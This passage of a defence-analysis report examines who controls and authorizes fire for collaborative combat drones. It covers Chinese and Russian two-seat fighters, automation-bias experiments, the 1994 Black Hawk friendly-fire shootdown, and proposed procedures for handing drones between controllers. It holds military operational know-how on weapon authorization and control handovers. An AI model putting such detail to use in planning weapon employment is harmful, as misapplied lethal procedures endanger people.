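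Somewhat better evidence comes from Wuhu Air Base in eastern China, home of the 9th Aviation Brigade. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*. The paper relies on a maintainer affiliated with the brigade, who claimed that the unit had helped validate new J-20 tactics for "coordinated penetration operations" with drones. The institute takes the phrase to mean getting through enemy air defenses together, probably to suppress or destroy them. It says combat units first took part in such work in 2024 and judges that China has probably made significant progress.

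That is more favorable than the same institute's earlier assessment in April 2025, when John Chen and Emilie Stuart called the Chinese concept rudimentary and unproven in practice, according to Asia Times. Both judgments can be true, since an air force can test tactics for a year or two without proving the concept.

If the maintainer is right, Chinese work on drones has taken the important step from test pilots to an ordinary fighter unit. But a maintainer is well placed to know which aircraft took off and how often, and much less likely to know who controlled the drones in the air. The maintainer described tactics for the J-20 and did not claim that a J-20S crew was in charge. Fighters and drones can also get through air defenses together without cockpit control. An operator on the ground could run the drones, or they could fly planned routes timed to match the fighters'. So the Wuhu trial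 probably tested joint tactics, but it provides little evidence about whether a back-seater can direct drones.

### The S-70 and the single-seat Su-57

Russia's S-70 Okhotnik is a large stealth drone that the Sukhoi design bureau developed to work with its Su-57 fighter. In September 2019 the Russian defense ministry released footage of the two flying together in a test that lasted more than 30 minutes. According to Air Data News, the ministry said the S-70 flew automatically, extended the fighter's radar coverage and supplied target data for its long-range weapons.

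The Su-57 in that flight had one seat, so Russia began its teaming work without a back-seater. Russia also began with an easier division of labor than the one the Americans are testing. In the arrangement the ministry described, the drone finds the target and the fighter shoots it, so the pilot authorizes only the fighter's own missiles.

On October 5, 2024, a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 over eastern Ukraine, and the wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory. The usual explanation is that the drone had stopped obeying commands and the Russians destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Many accounts also identified the fighter as a Su-57. Both conclusions are plausible, but observers inferred them from distant video and the wreckage. Neither establishes whether the drone's controller was in that fighter, in another aircraft or on the ground, so the loss is poor evidence about the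 merits of any seat. If the usual explanation is correct, cancellation failed so badly that the Russians could stop their own drone only by shooting it down, which was possible because a fighter happened to be close enough.

### The two-seat Su-57D

The two-seat Su-57D first flew on May 19, 2026. Aviation Week's *Twin-Seat Sukhoi Su-57D Performs First Flight* (2026) reports that Sukhoi's chief test pilot, Sergey Bogdan, flew it for 40 minutes and found that it handled like the single-seat version. Sukhoi had converted the aircraft from a prototype that first flew in 2013. The flight tested the airframe, and no one involved described it as a test of drone control.

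Sukhoi's parent, the United Aircraft Corporation (UAC), said the two-seat Su-57D would train pilots and serve as a flying command post for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Vadim Badekha, who runs UAC, said it would also help the Su-57 sell abroad. Ruslan Pukhov, who heads a defense think tank in Moscow, thought India was the likely customer. India had long asked for a two-seat version. In 2018 it left a joint project to develop a fighter from the Su-57. The Su-57D may make its international debut at an Indian air show in February 2027.

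TWZ's *Russia's New Two-Seat Su-57 Felon Takes Its First Flight* (2026) quotes Rostec, the state corporation that owns UAC, as saying that UAC's specialists developed the aircraft "on their own initiative". If so, the Russian air force may never have asked for it, in which case the second seat would reflect what a manufacturer hopes to sell rather than what Russian commanders have learned about controlling drones.

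In August 2026 Mikhail Strelets, the director of the Sukhoi design bureau, made the strongest statement about drones. In Zvezda's *Двухместный Су-57 дает подойти к реализации технологии шестого поколения* (2026), a report by the Russian defense ministry's television channel, he said that the second cockpit lets Russia "approach" the technology of controlling drones from an airborne command post. One crew member would manage S-70s, or groups and swarms of drones, while the other concentrated on the main combat task. Rostec repeated the point two weeks later. Lenta.ru's *«Ростех» назвал ключевые задачи двухместного Су-57* (2026) reports that Rostec also named pilot training as a main task, in which trainees could practice kinds of flying that simulators can't reproduce. Strelets and Rostec both said the aircraft would also be used to test a combat AI that UAC is still developing.

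Smaller hints also suggest that Sukhoi is serious about drones. The prototype's tail carries a logo with the outlines of a Su-57 and an S-70, though an earlier prototype had a similar one. The Aviationist (2026) also describes a 2023 Russian patent for a two-seat stealth aircraft that would act as a command post for mixed groups of aircraft. In the patent, the onboard equipment analyzes information and issues "recommendations to the crew and / or commands to the group of aircraft". The second option could let the software direct the group without the back-seater approving each order. It is not publicly known whether the patent is related to the Su-57D.

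Air Data News points out that controlling one S-70 in a test is far easier than controlling a formation of combat drones while an enemy jams the links. It adds that Sukhoi has published nothing that would let outsiders judge how close it is to doing the latter. The 2019 flight is still the only Russian teaming flight with published details, and its crewed aircraft had a single seat.

### What the second seat proves

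A second seat might mean that Chinese and Russian planners think one person can't fly a fighter and command drones at the same time. Wang and Liu argued this openly, and Fu and Strelets gave similar reasons. Wang and Liu were writing about tactics at a military college, so not all four can be dismissed as salesmen.

The second seat could also compensate for weaker automation, since drones that need frequent instructions take more people to control. No public test compares Chinese or Russian autonomy with American autonomy closely enough to confirm this. Campbell thinks China wants AI and more crew members together, which would make the second seat a lasting preference. Observers first spotted the J-20S in 2021, so AVIC's designers must have settled on two seats by then, when software could do much less than it can in late 2026. Their choice may therefore be a poor guide to how many people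 are needed to control the drones now arriving, even if it was right for the drones they expected.

The second seat could also be for training, jamming, directing strikes, export sales, or carrying someone who can fly home if the pilot is wounded. Any of these could justify a second cockpit in an air force that had no drones. TWZ expects the Su-57D's altered shape to reduce its stealth and performance to some extent. Sukhoi presumably thought the seat was worth that loss, but we can't tell from this which use it had in mind.

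Neither country has committed to back-seaters. Russia has flown the S-70 with a single-seat fighter and has 76 Su-57s on order, while the two-seat Su-57D is one converted prototype. An exercise in which single-seat and two-seat crews directed the same drones against the same defenses would provide better evidence, if outsiders could examine the results. Without that, the Chinese and Russian aircraft show that other planners take the workload problem seriously, but not that a second seat solves it, so an American commander shouldn't give them much weight when choosing a controller.

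### Who authorizes the weapons

Chinese and Russian descriptions of the second crew member leave unclear whether the back-seater, the pilot or a commander on the ground would authorize a drone to fire. Fu speaks of coordinating the drones' strikes, and Strelets speaks of controlling the drones. The J-16 back-seater's old title of "weapon controller" suggests that the back-seater could have this authority in China, but a person can operate a weapon on someone else's authority.

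Their diplomatic positions allow any of these. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones whose features include no human involvement throughout the task and no means of stopping them once started. A wingman that attacks within release parameters and that its controller can call off would not fit that description. Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how humans control its weapons.

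In November 2026 the United States announced what sounded like a firmer Chinese commitment. The day after President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. His wording shifted during the interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions", then saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

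These promises are very different. The first could cover every missile that a wingman fires. Under the last, a general could approve an air campaign and leave the drones to choose their targets, because a human was involved when the operation began. Even the first requires only that a human be "involved", and a person who taps "approve" without looking would meet that requirement.

Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The Chinese account did call for keeping AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), but that general principle could apply to a chatbot as easily as to a missile.

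An earlier agreement was narrower and better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement, and China's official summary echoed it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. No comparable text covers conventional weapons such as a wingman's missiles. Until one does, an American commander can't infer from the Shenzhen talks that a human in a J-20S, or anywhere else, will approve each shot a Chinese drone takes.

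## Whether a second person makes the decision to fire more careful

The arguments for a back-seater and for a battle manager both rest on the assumption that a decision to fire is more careful when more than one person takes part. Whether that is true depends on the second person's role. A helper takes over other work so that the person deciding has more time. A checker examines the decision and objects if something looks wrong. A consenter must approve the shot before the drone can fire.

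In the simplest two-seat arrangement, the pilot flies and the back-seater judges the contacts alone. The back-seater has more time to do this than a lone F-22 pilot would, but nobody checks the judgment. A second person assigned to check it could catch a mistake, but would have to notice it and speak up before the missile leaves, because the shot goes ahead unless they object. Requiring that person's consent would stop the shot from going ahead by default, but people can consent without checking, just because a colleague asked them to press the button.

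Helping is the most plausible of these. The Apache gunners in the Army's simulator could watch their screens because the pilots were looking outside. The evidence for checking is much less encouraging.

### The crew experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without verifying it. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier measured it in simulated cockpits, counting two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a wingman's controller overlooks a friendly fighter near the target that the software hadn't flagged. In a commission error, they follow the machine's advice although other information contradicts it, as when the controller approves a shot at an airliner that the software has labeled hostile.

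*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

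Skitka then added a second person. This time 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display and also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both of them that they were responsible for monitoring.

Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported the same result in a journal.

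Participants followed a little over half of the wrong directives. If two people had checked each directive independently, and either could have stopped the error, both would have followed a wrong one only about 29 percent of the time. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from adding a second person, but probably not one that large. So the two students in a pair were not acting as independent checks.

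One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A related effect is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else could. The students had similarly left the gauges to the automated aid, and people with a co-pilot can leave them to the co-pilot as well.

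The experiment is limited because the participants were students with nothing at stake and their co-pilots were busy with arithmetic. Professional pilots also showed automation bias in a parallel NASA simulation, but they all flew in two-person crews, so the simulation can't show whether a pair is better than one pilot. Skitka's experiment also tested only checking, as the co-pilots didn't take over any of the pilot's tasks. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument that a back-seater gives the decision-maker more time, but it does make it risky to assume that the decision-maker will spend that time checking.

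Only one of Skitka's remedies worked. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, but this had no effect. Telling people that they must verify did not help either. Students who learned beforehand about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, about a third fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong directive at least gives people something to check.

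Holding people accountable is another common suggestion, but the evidence for it is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights with similar traps. Making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing information that had not been there. When a wingman fires, a recording of the display is therefore better evidence than either crew member's memory of it.

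These experiments are decades old, but newer drones don't make their result obsolete. Scielzo and Lin's 2025 study of people directing four CCA tested participants one at a time. The Air Force could repeat Skitka's comparison in the same kind of simulator, with lone pilots and two-person crews judging the same contacts, some of them falsely labeled.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds from their own government. A U.S. E-3 radar aircraft was over Turkey to identify unknown aircraft and warn of threats. Air Force investigators took testimony from 137 witnesses, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, later reviewed their work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

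The radar crew knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, but the F-15 pilots did not. The F-15s were there to check the zone for hostile aircraft before others entered. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the lead pilot detected a low, slow contact two minutes after entering. He queried its transponder in two modes. One gave no friendly reply, and the other gave a friendly reply for only about a second. He reported the contact to the radar aircraft, and a controller answered that there was nothing at that position. After a second report, a controller confirmed radar returns there but did not say that they might be friendly.

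The radar crew had the information to identify the helicopters as friendly. According to GAO, the crew's equipment began picking up friendly transponder replies from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies were intermittent at first, then continuous for two minutes. For the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens to tell apart.

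The F-15 pilots then flew past the helicopters to identify them by eye. By their own accounts, the lead pilot looked for three to four seconds and the wingman for two to three. Air Force investigators concluded that at their speed, height and distance, neither pilot was likely to have seen the markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew with weapons on their stub wings. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks in the same place. He asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said had meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile.

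### How each person relied on another

The lead pilot asked his wingman to check the identification, and the reply sounded as if he had. The lead pilot, a captain, may have found that reply harder to question because his wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded their squadron. A captain could easily assume that his commander would have spoken up if something were wrong. The wingman had just heard the lead pilot name the type of helicopter. He told GAO that they should have taken another pass, but that he had been comfortable with the decision at the time.

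Both pilots also relied on the radar crew to tell them about any friendly aircraft. They had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be in the zone, and the controllers said nothing to contradict that.

Leveson and colleagues found that several controllers aboard the E-3 had overlapping duties. The controller who handled traffic to and from the zone was still responsible for the helicopters and thought they were near the zone's edge. The controller responsible for aircraft inside the zone didn't know the helicopters were there. Another officer noticed that the helicopters' symbol was no longer attached to a radar track and put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. Nobody answered, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. The surveillance team thought it was responsible only for the area south of the no-fly zone, while the other controllers thought it identified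 unknown aircraft everywhere.

The Air Force put two experienced officers on the E-3 to catch mistakes, answer questions and explain local practice, because it was the crew's first day working together. During the flight, one took a break in the galley and the other read a book and napped. The officer in charge of the crew had flown only one mission in the previous three months, according to the investigators' opinion that GAO reprinted.

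Another officer aboard, the Airborne Command Element, could also have stopped the attack. He represented the director of air operations, and fighter pilots were supposed to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. The pilots did not contact him directly. He heard about the intercept anyway, but didn't intervene, because he thought they had not yet committed to an attack. He expected them to ask for guidance and was surprised by how quickly they acted. GAO found it difficult to predict whether a direct report would have changed the outcome.

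He had real authority, but using it could be unpleasant. About a week earlier, the officer on duty in the same post had told F-15 pilots to break off an intercept of an Iraqi fighter, and they ignored several calls before obeying. That evening, some F-15 pilots asked the officer whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations backed him and told the F-15 unit's representative that the officer's word was final.

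The pilots had no need to hurry. The mission director told GAO that they could have flown back to Turkey, refueled and returned before the slow helicopters could leave the zone. The task force commander blamed their haste partly on rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later and might have claimed the kill.

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior who had survived friendly fire, wrote a book about the shootdown. His best-known explanation is "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. For example, the E-3 crews had stopped handing helicopters from one controller to the other, probably because most helicopter flights stayed near the edge of the zone and a handover seemed like wasted effort. This caused no harm until two helicopters flew deep into the zone.

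Snook attributed the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues disagree, pointing out that controllers usually kept control of the helicopters instead of handing them over, even when they sat next to each other. Their argument is more convincing, and it is a reason to doubt that crew members will check each other just because they sit close together. They may not discuss a contact unless one of them has the job of asking about it.

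Responsibility was just as hard to assign afterwards. Investigators examined the conduct of 14 officers. One investigator advised against charging the radar crew with negligent homicide, because the pilots' misidentification was a separate act that the crew could not have foreseen. Another recommended dismissing the charges against the wingman. He thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. Only the E-3's senior director was court-martialed, and he was acquitted. Each of these judgments may be legally sound, but together they show that we can learn little about who decided from how many people were involved.

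Many of the immediate corrections dealt with missing information. Commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily schedule, installed radios that let the Black Hawk crews talk to the fighter pilots, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. They also tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and defined the radar crew's duties more clearly.

### Requiring two people to act

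The Airborne Command Element had a veto, so the F-15 pilots could fire unless he stopped them. He did nothing, and they fired. If they had needed his consent, they could not have fired until he decided.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of mandatory consent. To launch an American Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control center check that the order is authentic and then must turn their keys at the same time, using switches too far apart for one person to reach. This prevents a single officer from launching without orders. It isn't meant to catch a mistake about the target, which somebody else chose long before.

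Giving the pilot and back-seater a button each would offer the same kind of protection, because neither could fire a wingman's missile alone, whether by accident or by exceeding their authority. But if the pilot presses because the back-seater already has, the second press doesn't make the target's identification more reliable. The Ghost Bat's missile shot in Australia also needed two crews to act, but apparently neither had to check the other.

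Consent is easier to enforce on a drone than on a crewed fighter. In 1994 the written rules required a report to the Airborne Command Element, but the missiles could be fired without one. A drone's software could be set to launch only after receiving separate commands from two named people, and practical drift couldn't remove that requirement unless somebody changed the settings. The drone could also require the second person to select a reason, such as the source used to confirm the target. People would probably learn to pick whichever reason was quickest to select, so instructors would still have to test them with false contacts.

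Requiring a second person's consent means missing more shots. Suppose each of two people answers in time on nine requests out of ten. If their delays are unrelated, both answer in time on only about eight out of ten. When the second person is in another aircraft, a jammer can also stop the shot by cutting either link. A missed shot matters little when fighters are policing a no-fly zone and can come back after refueling. It matters much more when enemy fighters are closing in and the wingman's missile may save its controller's life. Commanders could reasonably require a second person's consent in airspace with friendly or civilian traffic and let one person authorize shots where there is none, provided they decide before takeoff.

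### What the second person needs

To be a useful check, a second person needs information that the first lacks. Both F-15 pilots started with the same wrong belief about who was in the zone, so the second was looking for the same thing as the first. The problem may have recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), written within days, compared the two cases and suggested that the ship's crew, like the F-15 pilots, had been primed to expect an enemy. That was conjecture so soon after the event, but shared expectations are a plausible danger for any crew that has just come under attack.

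This favors a battle manager as the checker. A pilot and back-seater usually look at the same combined track, so if the software has mislabeled it, they both see the wrong label. A battle manager has another radar and a longer history of the contact. But if the wingman's software has already used the E-7's track to produce the label "hostile", a battle manager who confirms the label from that track is counting the same evidence twice. The display has to show which sensors went into the label so that the checker can look at a different one.

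Skitka told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring, but this wasn't enough. A better instruction would give one person a specific check, such as comparing the contact's position with the planned routes of friendly aircraft, and require a reply that states the result. A reply such as "No friendly flights within 40 kilometers" can be wrong, but the listener can't mistake it for a report of a sighting, such as "I see two helicopters".

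The check also delays the launch. If a controller spends ten seconds on a contact and then asks a colleague to spend another ten, the delay doubles. Crews can save some of that time by having the second person start checking as soon as the contact appears, without waiting for the first person's opinion. The checker then also forms an opinion before hearing a more senior colleague's. The pilots in 1994 had plenty of time for a check, but nothing made them use it.

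Finally, the checker must be able to stop the shot and expect support for doing so. A junior back-seater who contradicts a senior pilot, or a battle manager who repeatedly refuses shots that a fighter squadron wants, will be under pressure to object less. Commanders can say in advance that either person's refusal stands until they land, and can review refusals without treating a missed kill as proof that the refusal was wrong. The director of operations gave that kind of support in 1994, but only after F-15 pilots had ignored an order, and the next pair still did not call in.

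If a squadron can't provide these conditions, a second person may still be useful as a helper. To improve checking, the squadron would do better to start with the lesson on automation bias that cut commission errors by a third. Skitka gave it to individuals as well as pairs, so a lone F-22 pilot could take it too.

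## Dividing and handing over control during a mission

A commander can divide the powers that make up control among several people. In the Australian missile shot, for example, a fighter crew identified the target and a custodian aboard the E-7A authorized the attack. Control can also pass from one person to another during a mission. A ground crew could launch a wingman, a battle manager could direct it toward the front, and a fighter pilot could then lead it into combat. Each person would do the part they are best placed to do, but there would be more chances for confusion about who is in charge.

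### Matching the controller to the mission

CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* argues in detail for choosing the controller by type of mission. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS fellow, wrote it in 2024 with two U.S. Air Force colonels and a Marine colonel. They weighed the ability of a pilot close to the fight to react quickly to surprises against a command center's ability to see the whole campaign and concentrate drones where they matter most. For each mission, they asked which of these advantages would matter more in a hypothetical war against an equally capable enemy.

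| Mission | Who would control the drones | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter sweep, or attack on air defenses | The pilot leading the flight | The situation changes quickly |
| Air and missile defense of a wide area | An air defense commander, working through a radar aircraft or a ground center | Aircraft, ships and ground-based missiles have to work together |
| Planned attack on supply lines (interdiction) | A command center | Planners choose the targets beforehand, and many weapons have to arrive together |
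| Search for mobile ground targets | The pilot leading the flight | Nobody knows exactly where the targets are |
| Close support of ground troops | A specialist on the ground who directs air strikes | The ground battle changes quickly |

In one example of a sweep, two F-35s lead four drones each, and the flight leader learns that the enemy has more aircraft than expected. She chooses a prepared mission that has the drones jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back, regroup and consult a radar aircraft or the command center. In an example of interdiction, an Army battery and a destroyer fire a salvo of Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the command center sends drones to protect the missiles from enemy fighters. A pilot could lead those drones, but the center is already timing the salvo, and having it control the drones frees the pilot for other tasks.

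The reasoning is sensible, but it rests entirely on hypothetical scenarios. Nobody flew these missions or measured a controller's workload, and the enemy is deliberately abstract. In one scenario a single F-15 or F-35 flies with ten drones, a higher ratio than any Trevithick found in past proposals. Jensen and the colonels themselves call for wargames and for trials of cockpit controls at Red Flag, a large U.S. Air Force combat exercise. They say almost nothing about back-seaters.

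A bigger difficulty is that their tradeoff mostly concerns tasking. They expect humans to stay involved by "encoding rules of engagement", which sounds like setting release parameters in advance, but they don't say who would authorize weapons in each mission. A sweep is a good reason to let the pilot task the drones, because only someone in the fight can keep up with it, but it also leaves the pilot less attention than any other mission for judging a doubtful contact. Jensen and the colonels recognize that pilots may have more information than they can process, and want drones that can take initiative within the mission's limits, but that would mostly help with tasking.

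A commander could therefore follow the CSIS table for tasking and assign weapon authorization separately. On a sweep, the pilot could direct the wingmen while a back-seater or a battle manager authorizes their shots. The two would sometimes give conflicting commands, for example if the pilot orders a wingman to retreat just as the battle manager approves its attack. The mission orders should specify before takeoff which command takes precedence, and the safer rule is to always follow the command to retreat or hold fire.

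A July report in Breaking Defense (2026) casts some doubt on whether a battle manager may authorize shots at all. It said Pentagon guidance requires "a human pilot" to authorize an attack by a CCA, which, taken literally, would exclude battle managers and most back-seaters. The wording is probably loose, since Directive 3000.09 refers to commanders and operators, and the Air Force's statement on the Mojave live fire refers to a human operator. But anyone planning to give this authority to a non-pilot should read the guidance first.

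### Sharing drones between services and allies

The U.S. services have wanted to pass drones to one another for years. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Navy collaborating on 4 ‘fundamentals’ of CCA drones* (2023) reports that the Air Force and Navy agreed in September 2023 to standardize their CCA's architecture, communications links, autonomy software and ground control equipment. Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a similar agreement that included the Marine Corps and covered command and control. The Navy also planned to have both existing fighters and command-and-control aircraft operate its first CCA.

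Rear Adm. Andrew Loiselle, who then ran the Navy's air warfare division, said in 2023 that he was close to a signed agreement under which each service could control the other's drones. TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled* describes how a B-21 bomber on a long flight could take control of drones launched from a carrier, take them into defended airspace and return control to the Navy on the way out. If an enemy destroyed one control station, another on an aircraft, a ship or the ground could take over its drones. Having more stations makes the network harder to destroy but increases the number of people who might believe they are in charge.

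The Navy has shown that the controller can be far from the drone. NAVAIR's *US Navy General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station* describes a test in which Navy operators in Maryland used satellites in low orbit to control an MQ-20 on a flight from California, sending flight commands and receiving data from its mission systems. NAVAIR does not mention a simulated attack or a transfer to a second controller during the flight.

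Progress toward routine exchange has been slow. In 2025, Rear Adm. Michael Donnelly, who held Loiselle's old post, described how the three services had divided the work under a joint memorandum. The Air Force was leading work on the aircraft and its autonomy, the Marines were leading work on teaming with fighters such as the F-35, and the Navy was building on its MQ-25 tanker drone. He did not name a service responsible for handovers. TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025), which quotes Donnelly, also quotes Marine Col. Derek Brannon as saying his service still had a lot to learn about flying a drone beside an F-35 without a collision. In December 2026, Trevithick still described the seamless exchange of drones as a goal.

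Allies may also share drones. Ferguson, who runs Boeing's MQ-28 program, said that American and Australian fighter pilots would be able to take turns controlling the same Ghost Bat, because Australia builds it to interface standards that the U.S. government owns. "Your CCA is my CCA," he told Trimble (2026), in *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.* Boeing wants to sell the aircraft to more countries, which gives Ferguson a reason to stress how easily they could share it. TWZ's *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots* (2026) more cautiously described American control of Australian drones as a future possibility.

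A common standard lets an American pilot send commands to an Australian drone, but it does not determine whether the pilot may use the drone's missile. Two allies can have different rules of engagement, and a government might let a foreign pilot task its drone but keep weapon authorization for its own officers. Whoever hands over a drone to an ally has to specify which powers the ally receives and whose rules apply.

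### What Emerald Flag will test

*USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on December 3 that four CCA, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s, had flown about 2,870 kilometers from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. They were there for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft. The Air Force has not yet released results. The 96th Test Wing at nearby Eglin Air Force Base has led Emerald Flag exercises since 2020, and they usually concentrate on networks and command and control, which any handover depends on.

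Bartlett, of the Experimental Operations Unit, set out the aims of the exercise in September. It is to be the first live demonstration of the whole CCA "end-to-end chain", and the first time the drones join older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power. He expected the drones to play a small part. He wanted to learn, among other things, whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" work properly. That button could mark a contact for the drone to follow, or it could approve an attack. If it does both, a pilot could authorize a shot by accident.

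The Air Force hasn't said whether any of the four drones will change controllers in flight. The exercise would be a good chance to try it, especially since other services often take part. Useful results would include how long each transfer took, how long the drone was unable to fire, and whether every crew agreed on who the controller was.

### A handover in order

None of these plans sets out the steps of a handover, but the way two pilots exchange control of a crewed aircraft is a good model. The pilot flying says "you have the controls", the other answers "I have the controls", and the first repeats "you have the controls". The first pilot keeps flying until the exchange is complete.

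A drone needs a longer procedure because its controllers are in different places and it may carry permission to fire. CSIS describes a situation that would call for one. Some F-35s and their drones are on a sweep when a command post learns that enemy fighters are heading for a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post redirects the drones to protect it, and the F-35s continue alone at greater risk. Suppose the valuable aircraft is an E-7, and a battle manager aboard has to take over a wingman from an F-35 pilot. A sound handover could go like this:

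1. Offer. The pilot offers one particular wingman to one particular person and reports its fuel, its missiles, its current task and any attack under way. The offer changes nothing by itself. If nobody accepts it within, say, 30 seconds, it expires and the pilot remains the controller.

2. Acceptance. The battle manager first checks the link with a harmless command, such as a small change of altitude, and then accepts or declines. Someone with a long queue of requests should decline. On acceptance, the wingman's software switches to the new controller and tells both people that it has done so. It then holds fire until the handover is complete.

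3. Confirmation of targets and release parameters. The pilot passes on which contacts are hostile, on what evidence and how old that evidence is, along with the limits within which the wingman could fire. The battle manager reads the essentials back. Giving positions is safer than giving track numbers alone, because "track 14" on one display may be a different aircraft on another.

4. Cancellation of old permissions. The wingman deletes every authorization that the pilot gave and confirms the deletion. If the battle manager wants the same attack to go ahead, the battle manager has to authorize it again. This takes a few seconds, but it means that the person now in charge has made the decision.

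5. A named successor. The battle manager names the person who takes over if the E-7 is lost, and everyone involved acknowledges the name. The orders also define "lost", for example as 30 seconds without contact. The successor gets the right to take control but none of the old permissions to fire, and the wingman holds fire until the successor accepts.

The controller should usually finish or cancel an attack that is close to completion before handing over control. A missile in flight may still need target updates through the wingman, and the person who authorized that missile should stay responsible for it. If the controller is lost, nobody is left to offer the handover, so the procedure has to begin with the successor's acceptance.

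### Two controllers, no controller and permissions that last too long

Two people can both believe they control the same wingman if the message confirming the handover gets lost. The pilot thinks the battle manager never accepted and continues to give orders. Jamming can have the same effect by cutting a network in two. The battle manager's successor hears nothing from the E-7, assumes it is gone and takes over, while the battle manager is still working through another relay. If the wingman obeys whichever command arrived last, it may follow a task from one person and fire on the authority of the other.

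Computer engineers face a similar problem when two servers both act as the controller of the same data, and one of their solutions would work here. The wingman would keep a number that goes up by one with each handover, and every command would have to carry the current number. After the eighth handover, the wingman would reject a weapon command marked "seven", even if the sender didn't know about the handover. The exception should be a cease-fire command, which the wingman can safely accept from any authorized person.

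When a wingman has no controller, people may not notice. The pilot believes the battle manager has taken control, but the battle manager never saw the offer, and both screens show the drone flying normally. Its requests to shoot go unanswered. This is more likely when several people can see a request, because each may assume someone else will answer it (diffusion of responsibility). Every display should therefore show the current controller's name beside the drone. If nobody responds for a set time, the wingman should alert everyone on the network, go to a prearranged holding area, and eventually fly home.

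The most dangerous failure is a permission to fire that stays in force after the controller who gave it is no longer in control. Suppose a pilot allows a wingman to attack any aircraft from a certain formation west of a line for ten minutes, then hands the wingman over or is shot down two minutes later. For the remaining eight minutes, the wingman could still fire on the judgment of someone who is no longer watching. An aircraft at 270 meters per second covers about 130 kilometers in that time, so a friendly fighter that was far away when the pilot set the limits could enter the area where the wingman is allowed to fire.

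Deleting old permissions at the handover works only if the drone can receive the message. A jammed drone can't complete a handover and may keep its old permissions until the link returns, so every permission also needs its own expiry time.

### Three requests in 100 seconds

The choice of controller affects how quickly several requests are answered. There are no published timings for a situation like the one below, so its figures are illustrative.

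Three wingmen each detect an enemy fighter and request permission to fire at the same moment. Each wingman and its target close at a combined 600 meters per second, and they have 60 kilometers to cover before the chance to fire safely is gone, so the controller has 100 seconds to decide on all three requests. Each decision takes 25 seconds of full attention, so each person handles one request at a time.

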